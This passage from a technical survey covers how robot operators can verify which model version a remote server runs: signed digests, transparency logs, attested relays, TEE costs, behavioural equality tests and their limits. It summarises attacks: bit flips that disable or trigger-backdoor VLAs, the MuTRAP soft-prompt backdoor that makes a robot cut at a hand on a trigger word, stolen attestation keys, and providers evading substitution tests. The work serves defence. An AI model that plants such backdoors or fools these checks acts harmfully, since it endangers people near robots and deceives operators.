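A valid signature also doesn't show that the version is current. Suppose version 6 of the mug-grasping model sometimes lifts too fast and throws the mug, and version 7 fixes this. An intruder who controls the storage can carry out a rollback attack by restoring version 6 with its genuine manifest, and the signature check will pass. The intruder could also substitute a different model by the same developer. Kliukovkin therefore wants the check to compare the model's name and, where possible, its version number, and lists protection against rollback as an open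 question.

Pinning the exact digest prevents both substitutions, because only version 7's files match it. The operator then has to approve a new digest for every update and remove version 6's digest from the robots. An intruder might try to restore an old copy of the approved list. To defend against this, the operator can number and sign the lists, and have each robot store the highest number it has seen and reject any list with a lower number. If version 7 turns out to be worse, the operator can issue a new, higher-numbered list that permits version 6 again.

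A dishonest provider could also prepare a special version for one customer. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list that the provider can add entries to but can't remove entries from without detection. The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, so a robot can confirm that a version's digest is in the log by checking a few other digests, without downloading the whole list. If robots accept only logged versions, the provider has to log the special version too, and other customers and outside researchers can ask about it.

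The log's operator could still show different lists to different readers, or show an outdated list. Shiina and colleagues explain that readers can detect this by comparing the lists they received or by relying on independent witnesses. They suggest a log for CORDE's measurements and cite Apple's Private Cloud Compute as an existing example.

A logged measurement is more useful if outsiders can connect it to source code. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source gets the same image and measurement. Xie and colleagues build their relay this way and suggest that customers have coding agents audit the source. They planted ten violations of the relay's security rules in its code. One commercially available agent found eight, and another found all ten. A small test with known faults is limited evidence, but it suggests that an operator without security engineers could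 do some of the auditing.

### Closed models

Customers of a closed model do not receive the weights, so they cannot compute the digest themselves. They can still use it to check that the weights have not changed. Spoczynski and Melara note that several parties can verify a model's integrity without access to its parameters, although hardware attestation was still planned for their framework.

The operator can obtain the reference digest during testing, without needing the provider to supply it. Suppose the arm's engineers run 500 trial grasps through an attested server, which reports the same digest throughout, and approve the results. They add that digest to the robots' list. If the server reports it again in March, the arm is using the weights that passed the trials. The engineers still know only what the trials showed about those weights, and the digest will match even if the weights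 had a hidden fault from the beginning.

A different digest shows that something changed but not how much. If the provider saves the same weights in another file format, the digest changes even though the model behaves identically. The operator would then have to repeat some tests or accept the provider's explanation.

A Merkle tree lets the provider reveal part of a version. The provider can show the operator the scaling statistics along with P and H(W ‖ A). The operator computes S from the statistics, combines it with P and H(W ‖ A), and checks that the result equals the version digest. The operator can then see that the statistics belong to the right robot, while the weights, adapter and system prompt stay private.

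Digests can reveal more than the provider intends if outsiders can guess the contents. Wang and Tian point out that anyone who knows a message is one of two candidates can compute both digests and see which one matches. A short system prompt may be guessable. Anyone could also check whether a supposedly private model is an unmodified copy of a public one, which customers might welcome. To hide the contents, the provider can add a secret random value before computing the digest, but it then has to reuse that value until the version changes.

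Closed serving software is harder to verify because outsiders cannot read the source code to check whether the program that reports the weights digest uses those weights. Shiina and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party assess the software. The auditor would read the code, build the image, and publish the resulting measurement.

### Attested relays and request contracts

When a model's provider does not offer attestation, a customer can still check the relay that forwards requests to the provider. In Xie and colleagues' design, the code that handles requests and responses runs in a TEE and is 851 lines long. The client checks the attestation before sending anything. The relay's operator cannot read or change the data, and the measured code fixes the addresses it can be sent to. But the operator's software outside the TEE still chooses which approved provider account serves each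 request.

Wang and Tian let the client restrict that choice for each request. Their client sends a contract through the encrypted connection, after checking the relay's attestation. The contract has five parts:

C = (R₀, R, F, k, h)

R is the set of permitted routes. Each route specifies a provider, a model identifier, an account and a network address. R₀ contains the routes the relay may try first. F lists the permitted fallbacks and the failures that allow them, k is the maximum number of attempts, and h is the digest of an agreed price list.

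Suppose a robot uses a large remote planner, A, and its engineers have approved a smaller planner, B, for use when A is too slow. Then R contains A and B, R₀ contains only A, F permits a change from A to B after a timeout, and k is 2. The relay's operator has a similar policy, and the program in the TEE does only what both policies permit. If the operator's policy allows only one attempt, the relay will not try B.

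| What happened | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A answered | accepted | the relay may start with A |
| A timed out, then B answered | accepted | the contract permits this fallback |
| B answered without an attempt at A | rejected | the relay may not start with B |
| A refused the request, then B answered | rejected | only a timeout permits the fallback |
| A timed out, then B answered from another address | rejected | the address is part of the route |

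Checking against a simple list of approved models would have let all five cases through. The contract can stop a relay from sending every request to the cheaper planner and calling it a fallback. The relay also may not change routes after passing on any part of an answer, so a plan cannot combine output from different models.

After each successful response, the program in the TEE signs a close-out record that lists every attempt in order with its result. The record also includes digests of the request, the contract and the complete response, the usage the provider reported, and the expected charge. The client checks the signature, recomputes the digests, and checks that the attempts follow the contract. When Wang and Tian removed a failed first attempt from a record, the client rejected the record. The robot could also use the record to choose a lower speed whenever B made the plan.

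Wang and Tian sent 30 requests to a live language model through a relay in Amazon's cloud, and the client accepted all 30 records. But each contract permitted only one route, and they tested fallbacks only with simulated provider responses. Their relay also does more than Xie and colleagues' relay, because it interprets contracts and converts requests, so its code is probably harder to audit.

The guarantee ends at the provider's address, and Wang and Tian state that it does not cover which model the provider runs under the requested name. A contract for gemini-3.7-flash on Google's developer service would not have detected the redirect of 8 October. The relay would have sent the request to the right address under the right name, and the close-out record would have correctly listed a successful attempt at gemini-3.7-flash, even though Gemini 3.8 Flash generated the answer. Only an attestation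 from the provider's own server could link that answer to particular weights.

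## Cost, availability and failures of attested serving

To produce an attestation, a server has to run inside a TEE, a mode hardware vendors call confidential computing. The encryption that protects the TEE slows the server down. Three groups measured this slowdown for language models on recent Nvidia GPUs in 2026.

### Where the time goes

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. The machine had eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and Intel processors with TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines. The GPUs calculated almost as fast with protection as without it. Communication caused the delay, because a protected machine encrypts data sent between the main processor and a GPU, or between GPUs.

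The main processor controls a GPU by sending it commands, each of which starts a small calculation. Sending one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12 microseconds. When the serving program vLLM generated text for eight users at once, each step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. The number of commands explains nearly all of the difference:

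added time ≈ commands per step × 12 microseconds ≈ 185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

A server can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, protection made a step 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the commands individually, but only 4% longer when it replayed a recording.

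The serving program SGLang lost time for a different reason. It normally copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In protected mode the GPU had to wait for the copy, which reduced throughput by 34 to 39%. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker and made two smaller changes, the loss on a single GPU was mostly under 1%.

Both work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in a low figure. But they also published the high figures for unmodified software, which an operator will get by installing SGLang and turning on protection.

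### Results on older GPUs

For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a Google Cloud machine with one H100. For *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) used their own server with one H200. The table shows the overhead of protection in each study.

| Study | GPU | Model | Load | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
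| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 16 to 64 requests at once | throughput 34–39% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | 1 to 32 requests at once | within measurement noise |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at once, answers of 2,048 tokens | throughput about 3% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at once, answers of 256 tokens | throughput 14.4% lower |
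| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 new requests a second | 21.8% longer wait for the first token |
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 new requests a second | 27.8% longer wait for the first token |
| Schambach and colleagues | one H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | one request at a time | 11.2–38.3% longer wait for the first token |
| Schambach and colleagues | one H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 64 requests at once | 73.9% down to 35.2% more time between tokens |

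The H100 figures are a poor guide to a robot's delay. Even without protection, the average wait for Mistral-7B's first token was 280 seconds, according to the units in the benchmark's output. In a second test, the machine completed only about 1.5 Mistral requests a second, so with 10 new requests arriving each second, nearly all of the wait was probably time in a queue. A slower server has a longer queue, which would account for most of the 21.8%.

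The results are more useful for deciding how many robots can share a server. Without protection, the machine produced 17.7% more tokens per second with Mistral-7B and 21.1% more with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3 also reached its limit earlier in protected mode. With 32 requests in progress, its first token typically took 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without. An operator who tests a protected server with a few robots and then connects the whole fleet could see similar delays. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity on a single H100 as a starting point.

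### Estimating the cost for a robot

Language-model services process many requests together, which spreads a fixed delay of a few milliseconds over all of them. A robot with its own policy server sends one request and waits for one chunk, so the full delay applies to each request. Longer answers also reduce the relative overhead of protection. On the eight B200s, the loss fell from 14.4% to about 1% as answers grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, because most of the overhead came before the first token. Action chunks are short answers, but this overhead came from encrypted traffic between GPUs, which a VLA that fits on one GPU would not have.

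None of the three studies ran a VLA, but their results allow a rough estimate. In the closest test, Schambach and colleagues sent a single request, and the first token came 38.3% later with an input of 32 tokens and 11.2% later with 1,024. A VLA such as OpenVLA-OFT turns two camera images into 512 tokens, which is between those two input sizes. The cloud GPU in Pohland and colleagues' test generated a chunk in 60 milliseconds, so a delay of 11 to 38% would add about 7 to 23 milliseconds.

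Counting commands produces a similar estimate. If a VLA refines its actions in 10 steps and each step needs 181 commands, as in Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, the 1,810 commands would add about 22 milliseconds at 12 microseconds each. Recording and replaying the commands would remove most of that delay. This technique should suit VLAs well because they usually do the same sequence of calculations for every chunk.

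Copying the images to the GPU would add little delay, less than a tenth of a millisecond for two images of 224 by 224 pixels. Two such images contain about 300,000 bytes, and Asad and Grunseid's protected machine moved data in pieces of that size at roughly 5 gigabytes a second.

The example arm needs only one chunk a second, so an extra 20 milliseconds matters little. The delay matters more for a robot that requests several chunks a second or whose server already runs close to its limit. An operator should measure the overhead with the actual policy before buying hardware, since changing the serving software raised it from under 1% to almost 40% on the same GPU.

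### Costs at start-up

A robot needs the server's hardware attestation when it first connects and again after the server restarts. In EnclaveX, a system by Schambach and colleagues, attestation took 1.18 seconds on average, including 1.16 seconds for the virtual machine and GPU and 0.015 seconds for a separate attestation of the application.

Attestation will probably take longer in real use than it did in this test. The program that checked the evidence ran on the same computer as the server, so there was no network delay, and that computer had already stored Intel's certificates. The researchers also skipped checking the processor's signatures, because it was a pre-production model whose signatures Intel's software could not verify. They skipped GPU measurements that their checking program did not recognise.

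Loading the weights also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second with protection and 51.6 without. A VLA with 3.3 billion weights at 16-bit precision is 6.6 gigabytes, so copying it would take 1.9 seconds instead of 0.13. The delay would be negligible for a server that loads one policy in the morning, but a server that keeps switching policies for different robots would incur it at every switch. They did not measure how long the protected virtual machine takes to start.

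In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) produced a fresh hardware attestation for every response. Each attestation took 98 milliseconds to generate and 5 to verify on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE without a GPU. An ordinary signature takes well under a millisecond, which supports TME's approach of attesting the signing key only once.

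Jin and colleagues ran an agent and a filter for its answers inside a TEE, but the language model, GPT-5.1, ran elsewhere. The attestation therefore did not cover the model, as with an attested relay. An operator offered an "attested service" should ask the company which parts are attested.

### Who offers attested inference

The hardware is available to rent. Wang and colleagues used a standard Google Cloud machine type with one H100 and TDX. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were all promoting confidential computing for AI by 2024. Other industries already rely on TEEs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that software running in trusted hardware builds nearly half the transaction blocks on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

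An operator who has a copy of the weights, such as an openpi checkpoint, can therefore build an attested policy server on a rented machine. The cloud company supplies only the protected machine, so the operator has to build the rest of the chain from processor to robot. Wang and colleagues' machine ran without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the computer, and they do not claim that their configuration was fully secure. An operator should not assume that a machine is secure just because the vendor calls it confidential.

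Customers of closed models have fewer options. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock lets customers obtain an attestation through its API, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents one. Anthropic published a technical report on confidential inference in June 2025, but a provider can use TEEs to keep its customers' data private without giving them any evidence about which weights are running.

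Ansari classifies fifteen of the twenty mechanisms as "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider uses the underlying technology commercially, not that customers can use it to check a model. Ansari also finds that the ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates. None of the twenty is adequate against a well-resourced state-level operator. A robot's operator will rarely face one, but a provider that merely wants to save money can still refuse to offer attestation.

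### Physical attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack on current server TEEs. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes these TEEs as a way to protect virtual machines and GPUs even from attackers with full control over the computer. According to SecurityWeek, the attack requires physical access to the server and equipment costing under $1,000.

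The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. Some were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. With those keys, the researchers ran programs on a GPU outside any TEE and still passed Nvidia's attestation.

For a robot, a stolen attestation key is worse than stolen data, because the thief can run any model on an ordinary computer and sign a statement that the computer is the approved server with measurement 7c1e. The example arm would find a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the expected measurement. Requiring the latest security updates would not help, because the researchers took keys from machines that had those updates.

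Two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier. Both also needed physical access, but they targeted servers with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail was the first such attack on the newer DDR5. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a fix for TEE.fail.

How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the server. In a large data centre, an administrator who can log in to a machine may never enter the building, so a TEE still removes much of that person's power. At a small hosting company where the owner installs the servers, the person the customer wants protection from has the access the attack requires. A policy server in an unlocked cupboard on the factory floor is also exposed.

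An operator can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from the processors it rents, if the provider will identify them. A key stolen from any other processor would then be useless. But this would not stop a dishonest provider from extracting the key of one of the rented processors.

Schambach and colleagues designed EnclaveX to protect against an attacker who can physically probe the server's memory, but not against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker deduces secrets indirectly. The Hacker News describes TEE.fail as a side-channel attack, so EnclaveX's design probably doesn't cover it. An operator who read only that EnclaveX covers physical probing would expect more protection than it gives.

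Some attacks don't need physical access. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, published in 2023, as the first software-only attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. It also notes that in 2025 Google found a flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode (a processor's low-level instructions) on AMD chips with SEV-SNP. Manufacturers can usually fix such flaws with updates, so a robot should reject attestations from machines with outdated firmware.

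### Administrators inside the protected machine

Attestation can also fail to protect a model even when the hardware works correctly. Many providers manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs on many computers. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line with full privileges inside a protected virtual machine. The TEE keeps out the cloud company's other software, but it doesn't stop the administrator, who connects through a permitted interface.

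EnclaveX limits what such an administrator can learn. It releases decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and it turns off the functions that would let someone copy the application's memory. These measures protect secrets, but a robot's operator also needs to prevent changes, such as someone replacing the scaling statistics and restarting the server program. The simplest remedy is to leave remote command lines out of the measured image, although this makes it harder for the provider's staff to diagnose faults.

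### Weights that change after the measurement

A digest computed at startup does not reveal later changes to the weights in memory, and an attacker might not need to change much. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how many bits an attacker would have to flip to make a VLA fail. Earlier work had shown that attackers can sometimes flip bits in memory without permission to write to it.

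Gao and colleagues first tested OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits per weight. It completed 88% of a set of simulated tasks. After they changed three carefully chosen bits out of about 56 billion, it failed all 50 attempts. On three other sets of tasks, changing one, two and five bits was enough. Changing 300 random bits had little effect, so occasional memory faults are unlikely to disable such a model.

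Other VLAs withstood more changes. The Physical Intelligence models π0 and π0.5, which refine their actions in several steps, failed completely only after about 100 and 300 changes. The researchers also tested π0.5 on a real arm with six joints, which had to put a block in a bowl:

| Weights | Successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 14 |
| 100 random changes | 16 |
| 100 chosen changes | 0 |

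A collaborator wrote the altered values into the model for this test, so the test shows how the changes affect a robot but not that an attacker could make them. Gao and colleagues say published memory attacks have caused enough bit flips for the most fragile models, but they do not claim that anyone could cause 100 to 300 flips.

They also assume a server without effective error correction or protection against memory tampering. A TEE may provide that protection. Asad and Grunseid say that TDX detects corrupted memory and that protected GPUs also guard the integrity of weights, but their study assumed these guarantees and measured only performance, so it is unclear whether bit changes are a practical threat to an attested server. When the server has no TEE, bit changes are a stronger argument against relying on a startup digest.

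An attack is harder to notice if it makes a robot fail only under certain conditions. Gao and colleagues tried to make a VLA fail only when a checkerboard pattern was visible, but their changes also ruined its performance without the pattern. Three months later, *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported achieving this with 68 changes and an ordinary object as the trigger. In simulated tests of OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7, task success without the trigger fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. With the trigger, the attack succeeded in 90 to 100% of cases, by a measure that also takes performance without the trigger into account.

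In one experiment the trigger was a red mug. OpenVLA-OFT still completed more than 92% of its tasks when a green, blue or yellow mug was in view. An orange mug reduced success to between 65% and 83%, so a careful tester might notice something odd. If the example arm's engineers tested it only with white mugs, they would see nothing wrong. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model and a way to change the right bits. Zhao and colleagues made the changes in simulation.

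A server can reduce the risk by periodically recomputing the digest from the weights in memory and signing the new value. An attacker's changes would then go undetected only until the next check. Reloading the weights from a verified file at the start of each shift would also remove any changes made in memory. Error-correcting codes work continuously but take up space. Gao and colleagues estimate that even one check byte for every eight bytes would add about 0.9 gigabytes to a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights.

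Protecting only the most sensitive weights requires less overhead than protecting all of them. When Gao and colleagues protected 3.1% of OpenVLA's weights and repeated the search for damaging bits, the model still completed 60% of its tasks after 100 bit changes. This did not work for π0, where protecting 14% of the part that generates actions only shifted the damage to other weights.

### A backdoor in the approved version

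The approved version can itself contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, planted one in a robot planner. A language model on a central server writes the robot's plans, and each robot has a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that adapts the model to its work. The server receives the soft prompt P together with the task x, and its model F, with weights W, produces a plan:

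plan = F_W(P ⊕ x)

Here ⊕ means joining the two inputs. The attacker cannot change W but supplies the data used to train P, or runs the training. The same model plans well when given an ordinary instruction and writes a harmful plan when the instruction also contains a trigger word. In a simulated household, the meaningless word "herical" made a kitchen robot plan to cut a person's hand in every test. One soft prompt held up to 20 triggers, which makes the backdoor harder to find by looking for a single suspicious word.

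They also demonstrated the attack on a physical robot. Popular Science describes a robot on a Segway base that was asked to cut an apple, with the letters "CF" added to the end of the request. It put the apple on a cutting board next to a plastic hand, picked up a plastic knife and cut at the hand.

An attestation of the server's weights would still be correct if someone changed the soft prompt, because the weights would be the same. It would not reveal the change, partly because it doesn't cover the soft prompt, which reaches the server with the robot's request. The soft prompt shapes the output, so it belongs to the model version, and the operator would also have to compare its digest with an approved one.

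That comparison would catch someone who replaced a clean soft prompt after approval. But in MuTRAP the attacker acts during training, so the engineers would test and approve the poisoned soft prompt and store its digest as the correct one. Their tests would not reveal the backdoor unless someone happened to type a trigger. Every later attestation would then pass, because the poisoned soft prompt would match the stored digest.

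The operator needs other defences against this, such as controlling who supplies training data and checking the plan itself. The same research group built PROTEA, a second language model that reviews each step of a plan in light of the earlier ones. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is normally harmless, but not if the robot has just put someone's medicine in it. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, calls PROTEA "reasonably accurate".

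An operator could run such a reviewer in a TEE and get proof that it examined every plan. Jin and colleagues did this with a filter for harmful text. The attestations exposed every change they made to the filter's code, but the filter caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test.

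## Testing a remote model by its behaviour

Attestation works only if the provider offers it, and the big providers of closed models don't offer it to their customers. An operator can still test a remote model by sending it a set of ordinary requests, called probes, and comparing the answers with those of a trusted reference. The reference can be a copy of the model that the operator runs itself, the developer's official service, or answers the operator saved when the engineers approved the model.

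### Comparing two sets of answers

A single mismatch proves that two models differ only if each always gives the same answer to the same request. Most models choose partly at random, so the tester has to compare how often each answer comes up. For example, an operator might ask the reference model and the remote model 100 times each whether a mug belongs on the upper or the lower shelf. If the reference chooses the upper shelf 70 times and the remote model chooses it 62 times, the result is weak evidence that the models differ, because two identical models would differ by at least that much in nearly a quarter of such tests. If the remote model chose the upper shelf only 40 times, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

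The quality of such a test depends on its significance level and its power. The significance level is the share of unchanged models that the test wrongly flags, often set at 5%, and the power is the share of changed models that it detects. Power rises with the number of probes and the size of the change, so a test that reliably detects a different model can still almost always miss the same model running at lower precision.

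False alarms add up when an operator tests often. At a significance level of 5%, a daily test of an unchanged model raises a false alarm about every 20 days. The operator could repeat each failed test and act only if the repeat also fails. This reduces false alarms to about one every 400 days, but a test with 80% power would then detect only 64% of changes.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to commercial language-model services. They asked each service to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia text in five languages. They collected an average of ten continuations per fragment from the service and the same number from the reference.

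To compare two continuations, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. The test statistic, a form of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines these counts:

D = average match within the reference + average match within the service − 2 × average match between them

Suppose the reference answers "place the mug on the shelf" and "place the cup on the shelf", while the service answers "move the mug to a shelf" and "move the cup to a shelf". If we count words instead of tokens, the two reference answers match in five positions, and so do the two service answers. A reference answer and a service answer match in 2.5 positions on average, so D is 5 + 5 − 2 × 2.5 = 5. If both sets came from the same model, answers would match as well between the sets as within them, and D would be close to zero.

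The tester also needs to know how large D can get by chance. One method is to pool the two sets, then repeatedly split the pool at random into two new groups and recompute D. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a D as large as the original D, the test flags the service.

In trials with known changes, such as lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark in the text, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It always detected a completely different model, except when both models belonged to the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for some pairs.

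In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All the endpoints at one of the companies, Together AI, passed. Liang, one of the researchers, had co-founded that company. The researchers disclosed this and said they had not shared the work with any of the companies before publishing it.

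These results are out of date because both the models and the services have since changed. They also don't show what was different. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers also seemed less varied than they should have been. A sampling setting could explain that, though for a robot's operator a changed setting still counts as a changed version.

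### Ranking each answer against a local copy

A dishonest provider could recognise ten copies of the same request as a test and treat them differently. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Zhu, Ye and colleagues therefore send each prompt to the service only once. They use 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and generate 100 answers to each on their own copy of the model.

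Their test gives every answer a score. At each step, the local copy can list all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score depends on how far down these lists the answer's tokens were. The test then works out where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local ones:

r = (local scores below the service's score + U × tied scores) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service's answer scores higher than 62 local answers and ties with 4, and U is 0.5, then r is 0.64.

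One rank reveals nothing, because an answer from the right model can land anywhere between 0 and 1. But 100 ranks from the right model should be spread evenly. The test sorts them and measures how far they are from perfectly even spacing:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. With 100 prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. If 30 of the ranks were above 0.9 instead of the expected 10 or so, ω² would be large and the test would flag the service.

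Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD test, allowing each test 100 requests to the service. They varied the share of requests that went to the wrong model from none to all, and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. Higher numbers in the table are better.

| Hidden change | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B at 4-bit precision | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4-bit precision | 0.642 | 0.625 |
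| Mistral 7B at 4-bit precision | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| the same three models at 8-bit precision | 0.049 to 0.132 | 0.043 to 0.158 |
| hidden prompt that disables safety training (six cases) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

Neither test reliably detected a change to 8-bit precision. The rank-based test did better on most of the other changes, and it also tolerated a harmless formatting difference. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer from Mistral 7B. This shifted every character by one position, and the MMD test flagged the service in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

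The rank-based test requires a local copy of the model, so it cannot check a closed model. Zhu and colleagues also did not test whether a provider could recognise their probes.

### Small changes and noisy probabilities

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how a dishonest provider could get past tests like these. Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits saves memory and rarely changes which token is most likely, so the output stays very similar. The researchers trained text classifiers to tell the original models' answers from those of 8-bit versions. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, although similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time.

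Exam-style benchmarks did little better at telling model versions apart. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Asking the model for its name is even less reliable, because a provider can put "You are LLaMA" in a hidden system prompt.

A provider can also use the cheaper version for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version, the MMD test flagged the provider barely more often than it would flag an honest one.

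Comparing answers word for word with random sampling turned off is not a reliable substitute for statistical tests, because the same model can give different answers on different systems. When Cai and colleagues tested two models on 100 questions, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those of a local copy. GPUs and serving programs add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

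Some services return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token and contain much more information than the text alone. Even a small change in the weights shifts them. But the same weights also gave slightly different log-probabilities when Cai and colleagues changed the GPU type or the serving software, and grouping customers' requests adds more variation. The tester has to allow for this noise, and may therefore miss a small change in the weights.

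This shows that passing a text test is poor evidence of a model's numerical precision, but not whether 8-bit weights would change what a robot does.

### Resellers of well-known models

The clearest recent evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that sold access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they sent the requests. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The study tested three of the services in depth, with eight models on each.

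The worst result was for Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from a medical exam. Google's own service answered 83.8% correctly and the resellers' versions about 37%, a difference of up to 47.21 percentage points. LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to a few chosen questions, matched the answers in 11 of the 24 cases to a different model from the one on sale. It matched two of the resellers' versions of GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

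LLMmap identified all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though they did badly on the medical exam. The reason is unknown, but the resellers may have used different settings, or LLMmap may have been wrong. Either way, an operator who had checked only the model's identity with LLMmap would have accepted a service that gave far worse answers.

LLMmap matched the model one reseller sold as GPT-4o mini to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A set of difficult science questions would hardly have separated the two, since the real GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9%. On competition mathematics, they scored 14.4% and 3.3%. A robot test made up of easy grasps could also miss a substitution, because both models might perform about equally well.

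Zhang and colleagues checked both identification methods on endpoints whose models they knew. LLMmap missed 5% of substitutions, and Model Equality Testing missed 18.67%. The researchers warn against generalising their findings to the 14 services they didn't test. Like the results of the earlier study of routers, these rates are a poor guide to a factory's risk.

### Testing which tools a model chooses

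All of these tests need text, but a service for software agents may return only a structured command, such as the name of a tool and its arguments. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, EMNLP 2026) tests the model's choice of tool instead. It seems to be the published method closest to a robot's case, because it compares what a model does rather than how it writes.

The test measures which tool a model prefers when several do the same job, because training leaves each model with its own preferences. One probe asks the model to schedule a team meeting for Thursday at 2pm and provides four tools with the same description, named create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event and book_calendar_event. The test shuffles the order of the tools each time so that a habit of picking the first one doesn't affect the result. It also counts cases in which the model calls no tool or writes an invalid command.

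A full test uses 20 such probes and sends each one 50 times, which makes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar. The statistic is the sum of the squared differences between the reference's share of each choice and the service's share:

T = Σ (reference share − service share)²

Suppose that in the meeting probe the reference picks the four tools 30, 15, 5 and 0 times, and the service picks them 20, 20, 5 and 5 times. As shares of all 1,000 requests, the differences are 0.010, 0.005, 0 and 0.005. Their squares add up to 0.00015, and the other 19 probes contribute in the same way. Random reshuffling, as in Model Equality Testing, shows how large T could get by chance.

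Wang and colleagues compared the test with Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test on 36 open models. The table shows how many cases each test flagged as different.

| Comparison | AgentProv | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| two different models (630 pairs) | 630 | 630 | 630 |
| a model with itself (36) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| same weights, added system prompt (15) | 1 | 10 | 8 |
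| same weights, instructions for an agent program (6) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| same model at 8-bit precision (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| same model at 4-bit precision (2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

AgentProv also distinguished nine closed OpenAI models from each other, using OpenAI's official service as the reference. In smaller tests, it still detected 99.84% of the 630 pairs with 500 requests, but only 37% with 25.

Wang and colleagues count every flag in the third and fourth rows as a false alarm, because the weights had not changed. That makes sense for a customer who wants to know whether a provider is selling the wrong model. For a robot, the system prompt is part of the model version, and one new sentence in it could change which object the robot picks up. A robot's operator would want to know about 14 of the 15 changes that AgentProv did not flag. Model Equality Testing is better for this purpose, though it can't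 identify what changed and may also flag a missing space.

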